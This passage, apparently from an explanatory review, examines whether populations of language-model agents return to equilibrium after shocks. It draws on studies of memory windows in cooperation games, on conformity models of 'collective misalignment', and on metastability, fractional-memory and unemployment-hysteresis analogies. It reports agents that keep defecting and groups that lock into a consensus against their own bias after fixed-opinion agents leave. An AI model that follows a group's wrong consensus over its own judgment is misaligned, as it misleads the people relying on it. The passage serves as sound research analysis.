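| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

The figures are percentages of cooperative choices. Cooperation rose in all five models, and by more than 70 points in three of them, although the prompt was as long as before. The record's content therefore mattered more than its length. The researchers ran a similar test in the traveler's dilemma, in which some of the invented rounds showed mutual defection. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after an all-cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time after both.

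The last column of the table shows that the invented rounds did more than remove bad memories. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated about half the time when its window held only two real rounds, and nearly always when 78 invented cooperative rounds came before those two. A long record of cooperation seems to encourage cooperation, just as a long record of defection discourages it. If so, long memory might make a settled population harder to disturb as well as slower to recover, though no one has tested this by shocking such a population.

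The result supports the second view by confirming that behaviour depends on the record, so a record full of defections can hold a pair far from its earlier condition. But it also weakens the view, because different text restored cooperation without any change to the weights. The earlier condition still existed, and the agents could reach it if someone rewrote their records, even if they could not reach it by waiting. The test does not show whether one rewriting would be enough, because the researchers rebuilt the invented history before every round, so the agents always saw dozens of cooperative rounds whatever they had just done. A pair that received a clean record once, and then had to keep it clean, might have relapsed.

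Agents with different memories also behaved differently inside the same game. When one player in the trust game had a window of 2 and the other a window of 80, the short-memory player cooperated more in all five models tested. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, the short-memory player cooperated 32.3% of the time and the long-memory player 4.2%. These mixed pairs cooperated less than pairs of short-memory players, so one agent with a long record was enough to reduce cooperation. The pattern was less regular in the public goods game. Groups of Llama-4-Scout-17B with mixed windows cooperated about 90% of the time, more than groups where everyone had a window of 2 (82.6%) or a window of 80 (45.8%).

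Liu and colleagues varied memory but did not introduce a shock and then remove it. The defections in their games arose spontaneously, at times that were not recorded, and the reported figures are averages over whole runs, so they cannot be used to calculate a return time. The groups also had only two or three members, who met the same opponents every round. In a larger population with random pairing, an agent that defects would usually face a different partner next, and retaliation might be spread across more agents.

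### Larger groups and other games

Hishiki and colleagues placed 100 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a square plane whose opposite edges join. In each of 500 steps, every agent played the prisoner's dilemma with nearby agents and decided where to move. Payoffs were larger between agents that stood closer together. Each agent's prompt listed its last few interactions with each neighbour. With no memory, the agents gathered into large cooperative clusters and cooperated 89.9% of the time. Cooperation fell to 26.0% with a memory of one interaction per neighbour, 13.9% with two and 7.8% with three. With three, the agents were scattered and had about 2.5 neighbours each on average, compared with 17.6 with no memory.

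Return time is hard to measure for another reason in the condition with a memory of one. Clusters formed, collapsed and formed again throughout the run, so the population never settled at a value from which an experimenter could displace it. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite effect in a smaller model, Gemma 3:4b, whose cooperation rose from 27.9% with no memory to 76.6% with three remembered interactions. The current version omits the Gemma experiments pending further validation, so that contrast remains tentative.

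The experiment by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert comes closest to measuring how long a population takes to settle under different memory settings. Sixteen Gemini agents, each linked to three others, tried to agree on one of ten letters. One linked pair played in each of 1,600 rounds. The researchers tested memory windows of 2, 5 and 10 interactions with eight arrangements of links, running each combination 18 times, for 432 runs in all. They defined settling time as the round after which the number of letters in use never rose more than 0.5 above its final level.

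Longer memory had opposite effects on settling time in different networks. When the memory window grew from 2 to 10 rounds, settling time rose from 419 rounds to 615 in decentralized networks, where any agent is only a few links from any other. In centralized networks, which consist of tighter clusters, it fell from 926 rounds to 190. However, agents with longer memories left more letters in use in both types of network, and the clusters in centralized networks mostly just settled sooner on different letters. Judging by settling time alone would therefore give the false impression that longer memory helped these networks recover agreement.

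These runs began with empty memories, so settling time measures how long a population takes to reach its first stable condition, whereas a shocked population starts with full records. The result still gives a reason to expect that the effect of memory on return time would vary. The study also found a plausible mechanism for slow recovery. Agents that linked separate clusters were worse at matching their partners, and the disadvantage was larger with windows of 5 and 10 than with a window of 2. These agents receive conflicting letters from different clusters, and a longer record retains more of them.

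*When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a longer history mostly made agents' predictions more accurate. Fifty GPT-5 agents had to predict how many of them would take part in an activity at a given price, when taking part was worth more the more others joined. Economic theory predicts a definite number at each price. Without a history, the agents' typical error was 6.7 participants when the benefit from others joining was low and 14.0 when it was high. When prices moved steadily in one direction and the agents saw the longest history, the error fell to between 2.2 and 2.5 when the benefit was low and just over 5 when it was high.

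However, the order of the prices mattered. The researchers presented the same set of prices in other orders, swinging between high and low values. In the low-value case, agents with the longest history had an error of 4.3 when the swings grew and 6.5 when they narrowed. In some sequences, agents with the shortest history did worse than agents with none. In the standard theory past prices are irrelevant, so the order should have made no difference. This is the path dependence the second view predicts, but the errors are averages over a whole sequence and do not show where the agents ended up. They were also measured against a theoretical benchmark, not the agents' own earlier behaviour.

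Records can change agents even without a disturbance. Geng and colleagues measured shifts in stated belief that came from ordinary debate and reading. A population may therefore already have been changing when the shock arrived, which complicates any choice of baseline.

### Agents that remember defections and cooperate anyway

The evidence does not support the claim that keeping a record rules out return. Liu and colleagues classify the other ten of their 28 settings as immune to the effect of memory, with cooperation at 95% or more at every window, though their figures support a slightly weaker claim. Most of these settings fell far short of 95% with no memory, and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated only 0.4% of the time in the traveler's dilemma with a window of one. At windows of two or more, nine of the ten stayed above 95%. The tenth, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, fell to 90.2% at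 a window of 10 and was back above 98% at 20 and beyond.

However, in eight of the ten settings, the cooperation rate at a window of 80 was 100.0%, so the records contained hardly any defections to recover from. These settings show that long memory does no harm when agents hardly ever defect, but they don't show that agents can recover from defection.

The two remaining settings, both with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, are more informative. In the public goods game with a window of 80, cooperation stayed at 97.9% over the run, and the few defections that entered the record did not spread. At round 81, one copy reasoned that players had deviated in some of the 80 rounds but that the group was mostly cooperative, and it cooperated. This is the closest the study comes to a return with a long memory intact, although isolated defections are a much weaker disturbance than five rounds of forced defection by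 half a population.

The same record can also lead to different behaviour depending on how the model processes it. When Liu and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to answer without reasoning first, it cooperated every time in the trust game with a window of 80, against 6.9% with reasoning. But GPT-OSS-120B cooperated only 1.6% of the time in that game without reasoning. They also trained Mistral-7B further on 1,751 examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. Its cooperation at a window of 80 rose from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma. Since 98% of the reasoning traces selected for this style ended in cooperation, the training may have taught the model to cooperate as well as to look ahead.

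In the letter-matching game, by contrast, different models responded to the same record in nearly the same way. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of their agents' histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. Matching a partner requires little more than counting which letter the partner has used most often. Deciding whether to forgive a defection depends much more on the model, so after the same burst of defection, one population could return to equilibrium while another, running a different model with the same memory window, did not.

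## Third view: the failure to return belongs to the group, not to any agent's memory

A population can also fail to return when its agents keep no records. On the third view, the cause is the way agents respond to one another, so clearing their transcripts would not guarantee recovery. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) state this view in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, although they write about safety rather than measuring return time. They built groups of agents without memory and found that some stayed where a temporary disturbance had put them.

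### Groups without memory

The researchers tested nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 100 pairs of opposed opinions, from open versus closed borders to pizza versus pasta. Each agent in a group of 50 supports one opinion of a pair. At every step the program picks one agent at random, shows it the current opinions of the other 49 and asks which opinion it wants to support. The prompt leaves out earlier rounds and the agent's own current opinion. The program also renames the agents and shuffles the list each time, so no agent can acquire a reputation.

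The observable, m, is the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support opinion B. It is 1 when everyone supports A, 0 at an even split and −1 when everyone supports B.

One test gave Gemma 3 27B the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", with 25 runs from each of seven starting points. Groups that started evenly split consistently settled on the first opinion. When 70% or 80% of the agents started on the second, some runs ended on each opinion. When 90% did, nearly all runs ended on the second. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. A consensus is wrong in this sense if it goes against the group's own tendency, whatever the merits of the opinion.

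### One stable condition or two

To explain these results, the researchers measured how likely an agent is to choose A at each value of m. For almost all combinations of model and opinion pair, the probability closely followed

P(m) = ½ (tanh[b(m + h)] + 1).

Here b is conformity, or how strongly an agent tends to follow the majority, and h is bias, the model's own leaning towards A (if positive) or B (if negative). When b = 0, an agent is equally likely to choose A or B. When b = 2 and h = 0.1, it chooses A 60% of the time if the others are evenly split, 98.8% of the time if they all support A, and 2.7% of the time if they all support B.

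The curve determines how a large group moves. Count support for A as +1 and support for B as −1. An agent's answer then averages 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[b(m + h)]. Before the agent answered, its opinion averaged m, because the program picked it at random. With one update per agent as the unit of time,

dm/dt = tanh[b(m + h)] − m.

The group rests where m = tanh[b(m + h)]. The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve in m and the left-hand side is a straight line, so they cross either once or three times. If they cross three times, the outer two crossings are stable conditions, and the middle one marks the edge between them. As the bias grows, the middle crossing moves towards an outer one until the two merge and disappear. At that point the curve only touches the line, so the slopes are equal:

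b(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = ±√(1 − 1/b).

Substituting this into the condition for rest gives the largest bias at which two stable conditions can exist:

h_c = √(1 − 1/b) − (1/b) artanh √(1 − 1/b).

If b is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line and there is only one condition. The table applies the result to two groups with the same bias.

| | b = 2, h = 0.1 | b = 1.2, h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
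| Critical bias h_c | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Stable levels of support for A | 98.7% and 3.5% | 89% |
| Edge between them | 40% | none |
| After a shock that leaves 5% support for A | settles at 3.5% | climbs back to 85% in about 18 updates per agent |

The more conformist group stays displaced and the less conformist one returns, although no agent in either group remembers the shock. The less conformist group's pull towards A is weakest at about 27% support, where dm/dt equals h − h_c, or 0.053. A group with a bias barely above the critical value would move past this level extremely slowly.

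De Marzo and colleagues plotted every combination of model and opinion pair by its values of b and h. The region with two stable conditions contained more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They then chose 20 random pairs per model and, for each pair, started ten groups with 95% of agents on the wrong side. The region's boundary correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed on the wrong side from those whose groups returned.

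### Adding fixed-opinion agents and withdrawing them

Those groups started displaced from equilibrium. In another experiment, the researchers let groups settle, then added agents that always supported opinion B and later removed them. This is a shock in the full sense because it ends when the researchers remove the agents and leaves no entry in any prompt.

On the gender pair, 35 fixed-opinion agents joined the 50 regular ones. The regular agents moved to B and stayed there after the 35 left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, 225 fixed-opinion agents joined, making up more than four fifths of the group. The regular agents moved to B while the 225 were present, but returned to A after they left. The second shock was more than six times as large, yet it was reversible because the second pair lies outside the region with two stable conditions.

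The equation also predicts how many fixed-opinion agents it takes to tip a group. Let z be their number divided by the number of regular agents. The regular agents respond to the average opinion of the whole group, m_tot, which at rest satisfies

m_tot = tanh[b(m_tot + h)] + z(s − m_tot),

where s is 1 if the fixed agents support A and −1 if they support B. The group tips when a stable solution of this equation disappears. With b = 2, h = 0.1 and 50 regular agents on A, that takes 15 agents fixed on B. Removing the 15 does not reverse the change, but adding 6 agents fixed on A would. Fewer suffice in that direction because the bias helps them.

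The researchers tested these predictions by sweeping z. They started with 30 agents fixed on B, gradually reduced the number to zero, increased the number fixed on A to 30, and then reversed the process. At each level they let the group adjust for 50 steps and averaged m over the next 25. For the gender pair, the outward and return paths differed. With no fixed-opinion agents present, the group supported A or B depending on which kind of fixed-opinion agent it had last been exposed to. Hysteresis produces this pattern, but a sweep at a single speed can also leave a gap because the group lags behind the changes. Across all models, the observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones.

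De Marzo and colleagues conclude, "The group remembers what the individuals have forgotten." This memory consists only of the agents' current opinions. Because every agent responds to the same count, m is very nearly the full state, and the next step depends only on its current value. Transcripts usually break this assumption, but these groups satisfy it. The groups fail to return because they have a second stable state, which remains when individual memory is removed.

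### Why a wrong consensus does not last for ever

De Marzo and colleagues write that misaligned states can persist indefinitely, which is exactly true only for an infinitely large group. With b = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent facing unanimous support for B still answers A 2.7% of the time. A finite group usually drifts back to B, but a long enough run of such answers can lift support for A past the edge at 40%, after which the group moves to A without outside help. The wrong consensus in a finite group is therefore metastable, meaning that it can last very long but chance fluctuations eventually end it.

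Physicists know the equation as the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which every atom's spin points up or down and responds to all the others. For this model, den Hollander and Jovanovski (2019), in *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph*, give the average time to escape from a metastable state. It grows with the number of agents n as e^(nΔ), where Δ is the difference in height between the edge and the wrong consensus on the curve

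F(m) = −bm²/2 − bhm + ((1 − m)/2) ln((1 − m)/2) + ((1 + m)/2) ln((1 + m)/2).

For b = 2 and h = 0.1, Δ is 0.158, so every 15 extra agents multiply the waiting time by about ten. The magnet's spins and the agents' opinions flip by slightly different rules, which changes the factor in front of the exponential but not Δ. With that factor adjusted, the average escape takes roughly 200 updates per agent in a group of 20, 20,000 in a group of 50 and more than 50 million in a group of 100. For 50 agents, that is about a million model calls.

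The same group can therefore show hysteresis on one timescale and slow recovery on a longer one. Among many groups of 20, fewer than a tenth return within 20 updates per agent, and the rest appear to have settled permanently. After 1,000 updates per agent, nearly all have returned. Groups of 100 would still be displaced at the end of any practical experiment.

Even when a group returns, a return time describes the process poorly. Den Hollander and Jovanovski note that in large groups the escape time follows an exponential distribution, so a group that has already waited 10,000 updates is no closer to escaping than one that has just arrived. Each group stays put and then jumps, but the average over many groups declines smoothly, as in the linear model. An experimenter who saw only the average could mistake sudden jumps for gradual recovery.

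Small test shocks would not reveal the problem either, because the group recovers from them quickly near both the wrong consensus and the right one. A small displacement shrinks at a rate of 0.73 per update per agent near the wrong consensus and 0.89 near the right one. *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (Ma, Sudakow and colleagues, 2025) describes the same separation of timescales in the unbiased version of the magnet, which relaxes quickly within one condition and rarely crosses to the other. The exponent that governs the crossing time falls to zero as b approaches 1 and grows without limit as b increases. Stronger conformity therefore makes a displaced group look more settled and keeps it displaced for longer.

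Estimates of escape time depend on the least certain part of the response curve, the probabilities of the rare answers that contradict a nearly unanimous group. Small errors in fitting these probabilities lead to very large errors in the estimated waiting time. If a model never contradicted a unanimous group, a wrong consensus would be permanent once every agent had joined it.

### The effect of group size

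The calculation holds b and h fixed as the group grows, but real agents may respond differently to a longer list of opinions. De Marzo and colleagues also tested three models with 20 to 500 agents and found that conformity stayed level or rose slightly with group size, while bias tended to shrink. Both changes would make a wrong consensus last longer. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), by contrast, had reported in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* that conformity fell with group size in most of the older models they tested, until agents could no longer agree in a reasonable time. They estimated that this happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. A group whose conformity falls below 1 cannot keep any consensus, right or wrong. Because models differ in this way, the effect of group size on return has to be measured for each one.

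Large groups can also be more predictable than small ones. In the two-word naming game, Flint and colleagues found that small populations starting with empty records could settle on either word by chance, while populations above a certain size always settled on the same word, if they reached consensus at all. The threshold ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. So a large group may be very likely to reach its preferred condition from a fresh start but very unlikely to return to it after a shock.

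### Agents with short memories

Groups of agents that do remember show similar tipping. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli let populations of 24 or 48 agents settle on one of two names, with each agent seeing its last three or five interactions. They then added committed agents, which always used the other name. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% for one convention among Llama-3-70B agents to 67% for one among Llama-2-70b agents. Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned the weaker name even without committed agents. A shock that pushed those agents onto the weaker name would presumably wear off, as on the energy question. But the experiments kept the committed agents in place, so they measure how easily a convention is overturned, not whether it returns.

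Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied withdrawal in *Indirect tipping*, using agents with a memory of three interactions and calculations for very large groups. They found that the population often finishes moving to the new convention even if the committed group leaves before the change is complete. Since the committed agents' words soon drop out of every agent's memory, the population's own exchanges must complete the change. Reversing the change can be much harder than causing it. Among agents running a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% was enough to replace one label with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63%.

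Models of convention change that don't use language models suggest that individual memory mainly adds inertia. In *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), the committed minority needed to overturn a convention grows with memory length, but each extra step remembered adds less. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, found the same diminishing effect in simulated agents that adopt the behaviour most common around them over the last few steps. Longer memory also slowed the change once it had begun. On the third view, then, memory affects how large a shock must be and how quickly the group moves, but the number of stable conditions can depend on conformity and bias alone.

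Shymanski and colleagues also found that the tipping threshold depended on how long they ran the simulation. Given enough time, the minority behaviour took over in most settings. When an average of half the committed agents moved at each step, 200 steps without memory gave about the same threshold as 5,000 steps with a memory of ten. The committed agents never leave, so this does not test return either, but it shows how easily an observer can mistake a slow change for an impossible one. For the classical naming game, Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) found in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* that the time to reach consensus grows logarithmically with population size when the minority is above the threshold, and exponentially when it is below.

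### Objections

The experiments on memoryless groups are much simpler than most uses of agents. A choice between two opinions allows only two outcomes after a shock, return or the opposite consensus. In 2026 calculations by Flint's group with three conventions available, withdrawing the committed agents too early left the population on a third convention, which nobody had promoted, in 3–13% of cases. An experimenter who measured only support for the old convention would record a failure to return but not which convention the population had adopted.

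Every agent also sees every other agent. This matters less for groups in which links are missing at random. Den Hollander and Jovanovski prove that on a random network, where each pair is linked with probability p, the escape time grows with the same exponent as in a fully connected group whose interactions are p times as strong. The result does not cover networks made of tight clusters, where one cluster could return while another stayed displaced.

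De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of the instructions on three models. The response curve kept the same shape, but b and h shifted enough that a group might have two stable conditions under one wording and only one under another. Changing the prompt between the shock and the measurement could therefore create or remove a failure to return.

Finally, these agents have no tools or task, and stating a bad opinion has no consequences for them. An agent that writes code or handles payments gets evidence from outside the group, such as a failed test, which might act like a strong bias and make return more likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, payoffs matter and an agent sees only its own partners' moves, so its response may not follow the same curve. Before applying the boundary to such a population, an experimenter would have to measure how its agents respond to one another in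 their own task.

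## Fourth view: the population is still recovering, only slowly

On the fourth view, many populations that appear not to return to equilibrium are still recovering when the experiment ends. No known author argues this about shocked agent populations. The view is a reconstruction from ecological models, a dispute in economics, and the mathematics of slow decay.

The best argument for this view is that the experiments are short. Liu and colleagues ran their games for at most 500 rounds, and Hishiki and colleagues for 500 steps. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's letter game ran for 1,600 rounds, but each agent got only about 200 turns. In the models, many returns to equilibrium take longer than that. Agents that react at half strength to an ever-growing record need nearly 2,500 rounds to cut their defections from 10% to 1%, and after 500 rounds they still defect about 2% of the time. Fifty conformist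 agents need some 20,000 updates each to escape a wrong consensus, and they would look completely settled for the first 500. A finite run therefore cannot show that a population will never return.

### Memory that fades slowly

The most detailed model of memory slowing a recovery comes from Khalighi and colleagues. They start from an ordinary equation, dx/dt = F(x), where F(x) is the push that the system receives when it is at x. They then replace the derivative with a fractional derivative, which makes the past count. Written out, the new equation is

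x(t) = x(0) + (1/Γ(α)) ∫₀ᵗ (t − s)^(α−1) F(x(s)) ds.

Γ(α) is a constant, and α lies between 0 and 1. When α = 1, the equation is the ordinary one, in which every past push has the same weight, so each push moves the system once and its effect never changes. When α is smaller, a push loses weight as it ages. The strength of the memory is 1 − α, which was 0.2 in the 1,000 random models. At that strength, a push from 100 rounds ago counts 40% as much as one from the last round, and a push from 1,000 rounds ago counts 25% as much. Two systems at the same x can therefore move differently if the pushes that brought them there have different ages.

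One of their examples is a pasture, in which x is the amount of vegetation and B is the pressure from grazing animals. At B = 0.6, the pasture has two stable states, green and bare. Khalighi and colleagues raised B temporarily, then restored it, and calculated a recovery rate from the time the vegetation took to recover almost completely. The rate was 0.0295 without memory and 0.0031 with it. But memory also made the pasture harder to destroy. The smallest temporary increase in B that left it bare was about 0.19 without memory and 0.275 with it.

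Memory can also let a pasture recover after it crosses the boundary between the two conditions. Without memory, a pasture that is past the boundary when the extra grazing ends will go bare. In one run with memory, an increase of 0.275 carried the vegetation below the boundary, and it later returned to its old level. Past the boundary, F pushes the vegetation further down, but the pushes it received during the heavy grazing lose weight as they age. The displacement they caused therefore shrinks, which draws the vegetation back.

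A tiny difference in the grazing increase can determine which effect prevails. With an increase of 0.2755 instead of 0.275, the vegetation began to recover after the extra grazing ended, but then died out. Khalighi and colleagues call this delayed collapse. If agent populations behaved similarly, an experimenter could not rely on the direction of movement at the end of a run to predict the outcome. A population on the wrong side of the boundary might still recover, and one that had been cooperating a little more every round might relapse without a new shock.

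Memory of this kind can arise even if nobody stores anything. In another simulation, simple creatures moved and multiplied on a grid, and those that came next to an obstacle got stuck for five steps. The obstacles slowed the population's growth, but in the long run it approached a similar size. To test whether size alone determined the population's future, the researchers stopped the simulation at step 35 and restarted it in two ways, 300 times each. One set of restarts kept every creature in place, while the other kept only the number of creatures, scattered them at random and freed those that were stuck. Without obstacles, the two sets were almost the same 265 steps later. With obstacles, they still differed by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scattered populations usually grew faster. Two agent populations with equal cooperation but different files could differ for just as long.

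Memory may also change how long a displaced system takes to escape by chance. In the memoryless groups of the third view, a group that has waited a long time is no more likely to escape in the next moment than one that has just arrived. Khalighi and colleagues simulated a system with two stable states twice, with the same random disturbances, once with memory and once without. With memory, the system switched states 15 times instead of 23. Its median stay in a state was shorter (79 time units against 94), but its average stay was longer (350 against 226) because a few stays were very long. The longer it had stayed, the less likely it was to leave in the next moment. These results come from one pair of runs, but they suggest that an average waiting time could poorly predict how long a particular population will stay displaced.

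### Fitting the wrong model to a slow recovery

An experimenter who sees a slow recovery will probably fit a model without memory to it. To test this approach, Khalighi and colleagues generated curves from the pasture model with memory and fitted the same model without memory to them. The fit was good, but the fitted model put the tipping point at a grazing pressure of about 0.8, when the true value was about 1.2. It also estimated two temporary changes in grazing, of 1 and 1.5, as 0.63 and 1.01. A model can therefore fit the recovery well and still be wrong about where the population would tip.

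Much of this error comes from the fitted growth rate of the vegetation, which was also too low, at 0.57 instead of 0.8. In this model the tipping point equals r(K + A)²/4K, where r is the growth rate and K and A are two other constants. As a multiple of r, the tipping point changed only from 1.60 to 1.51. The error would matter most to someone comparing the fitted threshold with a pressure measured separately, such as a count of animals.

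All these results come from equations in one variable with a single form of memory, and Khalighi and colleagues acknowledge that other forms may behave differently. An agent with a ten-round window can read all ten rounds and nothing older, so its past does not fade gradually as it does in these equations. The agent closest to the model is one that keeps everything but attends less to older entries.

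### When displacement falls as a power law

Near an equilibrium, the fractional equation becomes D^α x = −λx, where x is the displacement, D^α is the fractional derivative and λ sets the strength of the pull back to equilibrium. The displacement falls exponentially only when α = 1. Otherwise it eventually falls as a power law, in proportion to 1/t^α. The table compares ordinary recovery at k = 0.2 with fractional recovery at α = 0.5, where the displacement eventually falls as 1/√t. Both have a natural timescale of five rounds (λ² = 0.2 in the fractional case).

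| Displacement falls to | No memory | Memory, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 rounds | 3 rounds |
| 10% | 11.5 rounds | 154 rounds |
| 1% | 23 rounds | 15,900 rounds |

Without memory, going from 10% to 1% takes as long as going from 100% to 10%, but with memory, reaching 1% takes about 100 times as long as reaching 10%. With the weaker memory of the 1,000 random models, each tenfold reduction eventually takes about 17 times as long as all the recovery before it.

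A power-law recovery therefore has no single return time. Memory speeds up recovery if recovery is defined as halving the displacement, but makes it hundreds of times slower if it requires regaining 99% of the loss. Khalighi and colleagues similarly report that in their earlier work memory could either raise or lower resilience, depending on the threshold for counting a system as recovered. Pimm's fixed-fraction measure would still give a return time, but one that depends heavily on the fraction chosen.

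The recovery rate is not constant either. If x falls as 1/√t, its relative rate of decay is 1/(2t), which is 0.05 per round at round 10 and 0.0005 at round 1,000. An experimenter who fitted an exponential to rounds 100 to 200 would get a rate of 0.0035 per round and expect a tenfold reduction from round 100 to take about 660 rounds, but it would take 9,900.

Agents could plausibly recover in this way. Those that react at half strength to an append-only record follow the square-root law on average, with t replaced by the length of the record. A finite window limits how long the slow part can last, because old rounds eventually leave the prompt. During the run, though, a power law can look very much like a sum of two or three exponentials, and Herrera-Marín's proof implies that a record of the observable alone cannot distinguish them.

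### Unemployment: permanent or merely persistent

Economists have argued over the same problem. Unemployment in Western Europe rose in the 1970s and was still high in the mid-1980s, long after the oil shocks that had started the rise. Many economists expected it to fall back to a natural rate. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers proposed in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (1986) that high unemployment had helped to sustain itself. In one version of their account, people who still have jobs bargain for wages that protect those jobs, with little regard for people who have lost theirs. After a recession there are fewer workers to protect, so the lower level of employment persists.

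Let ρ be the share of its displacement that a series keeps from one period to the next. If ρ is below 1, the series returns. If ρ = 1, it has what economists call a unit root and stays, on average, wherever a shock puts it. Blanchard and Summers pointed out that hysteresis strictly requires ρ = 1, but they also used the word for values close to 1. The difference between ρ = 1 and a value just below it may hardly matter for policy over a few years, but it determines whether a return time exists.

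Statistical tests often cannot distinguish slow recovery from a permanent shift. The usual tests assume that shocks never fade (ρ = 1) and reject that assumption only if the data clearly contradict it. Their power, the chance of detecting a recovery that is under way, is low when ρ is just below 1 and the series is short. Failing to reject ρ = 1 is therefore weak evidence that a shock was permanent, though it is easy to report it as a finding of permanence.

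Suppose a shock lowers cooperation by 40 points and the population keeps 98% of its displacement each round. After 50 rounds, 36% of the displacement remains, or about 15 points. If the population kept all of it (ρ = 1), cooperation would still be 40 points down on average. But if chance also moves cooperation by about 4 points a round, a population with ρ = 1 will typically be about 28 points from that average by round 50. A 15-point gap would therefore be unsurprising whether the population is recovering slowly or not at all.

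Economists could not rerun the 1970s, but an experimenter can shock twenty copies of the same population. Averaging over the copies reduces the chance variation from 28 points to about 6, which is small enough to distinguish 15 from 40. Averaging would not help if ρ were 0.999, because after 50 rounds the population would still have 95% of its displacement, which twenty copies could not distinguish from 100%.

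### Long transients

Ecologists have found many systems that stay in one condition for a long time without being at equilibrium. *Transient phenomena in ecology* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2018) classifies the causes. One is a "ghost", which occurs when a stable condition has just disappeared but the system still slows down near where it was, and may linger there before moving on. Another is a "crawl-by", in which the system drifts close to an unstable equilibrium and takes a long time to leave.

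In the conformity model of De Marzo and colleagues, a group can recover very slowly when its bias is just too high for a wrong consensus to be stable, an effect known as a ghost. With a conformity of 1.2, the wrong consensus is stable only if the bias is below 0.047. If the bias is 0.001 above that value, a large group displaced to the wrong side will still take about 140 updates per agent to get past the region around 30% support. If the bias is only 0.0001 above it, this takes about 450. An experimenter who stopped after 100 updates per agent would find the group still on the wrong side and might well report hysteresis.

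Crawl-bys are usually less of a problem, because the delay grows only logarithmically as the shock brings the population closer to the tipping point. In the model where defection rests at 10% and tips at 30%, a shock that lifts it to 29% takes 26 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its original size, and one that lifts it to 29.9% takes about 37.

Long transients support the fourth view, but if any displaced population might still be on its way back, no observation can refute it. The view even holds for the finite conformist groups in the third view, because chance eventually frees them from a wrong consensus, although a group of 100 may need more than 50 million updates per agent. Calling such a group slow to recover would be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to leave it running. The fourth view is worth holding only if it comes with a predicted recovery time, based on a mechanism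 that someone has measured.

Liu and colleagues report whole-run averages, which cannot show whether cooperation was slowly recovering near the end. No known experiment has kept a displaced population running many times longer to see whether it returned to equilibrium.

### Does slow recovery still warn of a tipping point?

In the theory of critical slowing down, slow recovery means that a tipping point may be near. Khalighi and colleagues argue that memory breaks this link because it slows recovery even when a system is far from tipping. In their models, systems that recovered more slowly also needed a larger shock to tip them, so the populations slowest to recover could also be among the hardest to tip.

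This conclusion, however, depends on what the memory does. In the worked example of the first view, old records held cooperation down, and slowing their removal eventually stopped recovery. Memory slowed the return there by bringing the tipping point closer. Slow recovery in a population with records may therefore mean that a tipping point is near, or only that memory is delaying the return. Changing something else, such as the payoffs, while holding the memory settings fixed helps distinguish the two cases. If recovery then slows, the memory setting alone cannot explain the change.

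Many researchers look for the warning in ordinary fluctuations instead of shocks, and memory complicates this too. Khalighi and colleagues compared a system with a memory strength of 0.3 to a memoryless one under identical random disturbances. Sampled at short intervals, the system with memory varied more, and its consecutive values were less alike. When they averaged the data over longer blocks, the order reversed and the system with memory looked more persistent. Memory can therefore raise or lower the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next, depending on how often the experimenter measures.

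The disturbances can also have memory. In the theory that Kuehn and colleagues extend, the variance of a system under independent disturbances is proportional to 1/k, so it grows tenfold when the recovery rate k falls from 0.2 to 0.02. They also studied fractional Brownian motion, in which disturbances in one direction tend to be followed by others in the same direction. The Hurst index H measures this persistence and is 0.5 for independent disturbances and close to 1 for very persistent ones. The variance is then proportional to 1/k^(2H), so at H = 0.9 the same fall in k raises it about 63-fold.

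The variance levels off near the tipping point when disturbances tend to cancel earlier ones. It is then proportional to 1/(1/τ + k), where τ is the time over which the disturbances remain correlated. With τ = 5 rounds, the same fall in k raises the variance by only 80%. If agents answer a defection with more defections, their records probably act more like disturbances that reinforce earlier ones. An experimenter who assumed independent disturbances would then be more likely to exaggerate the danger than to miss it.

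Kuehn and colleagues also point out that very persistent disturbances can make one kind of tipping point look like another. Variance rises more slowly near a fold, where a stable condition merges with its boundary and disappears, than near a pitchfork, where one stable condition splits in two. But under very persistent disturbances, variance near a fold rises as it would near a pitchfork under independent ones. Mistaking a fold for a pitchfork could be dangerous, because a fold brings a jump, while some pitchforks bring only a gradual change.

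*Impact of spinning on the early-warning signs in non-Markovian stochastic systems* (Bernuzzi, Blessing Neamţu and Rudik, 2026) extends these results to autocorrelation and to the strength of fluctuations at each frequency. When a system approaches a fold or a pitchfork, the rates at which these signs change depend on H, so an experimenter has to know something about the disturbances to interpret them. When a system approaches a Hopf bifurcation, where it starts to oscillate, the rates are the same for every kind of disturbance the paper considers, because the rotation mixes the past and removes much of its effect. That might make the signs easier to interpret in a population that swings back and forth between cooperation and defection, but nobody appears to have tested this with language-model agents.

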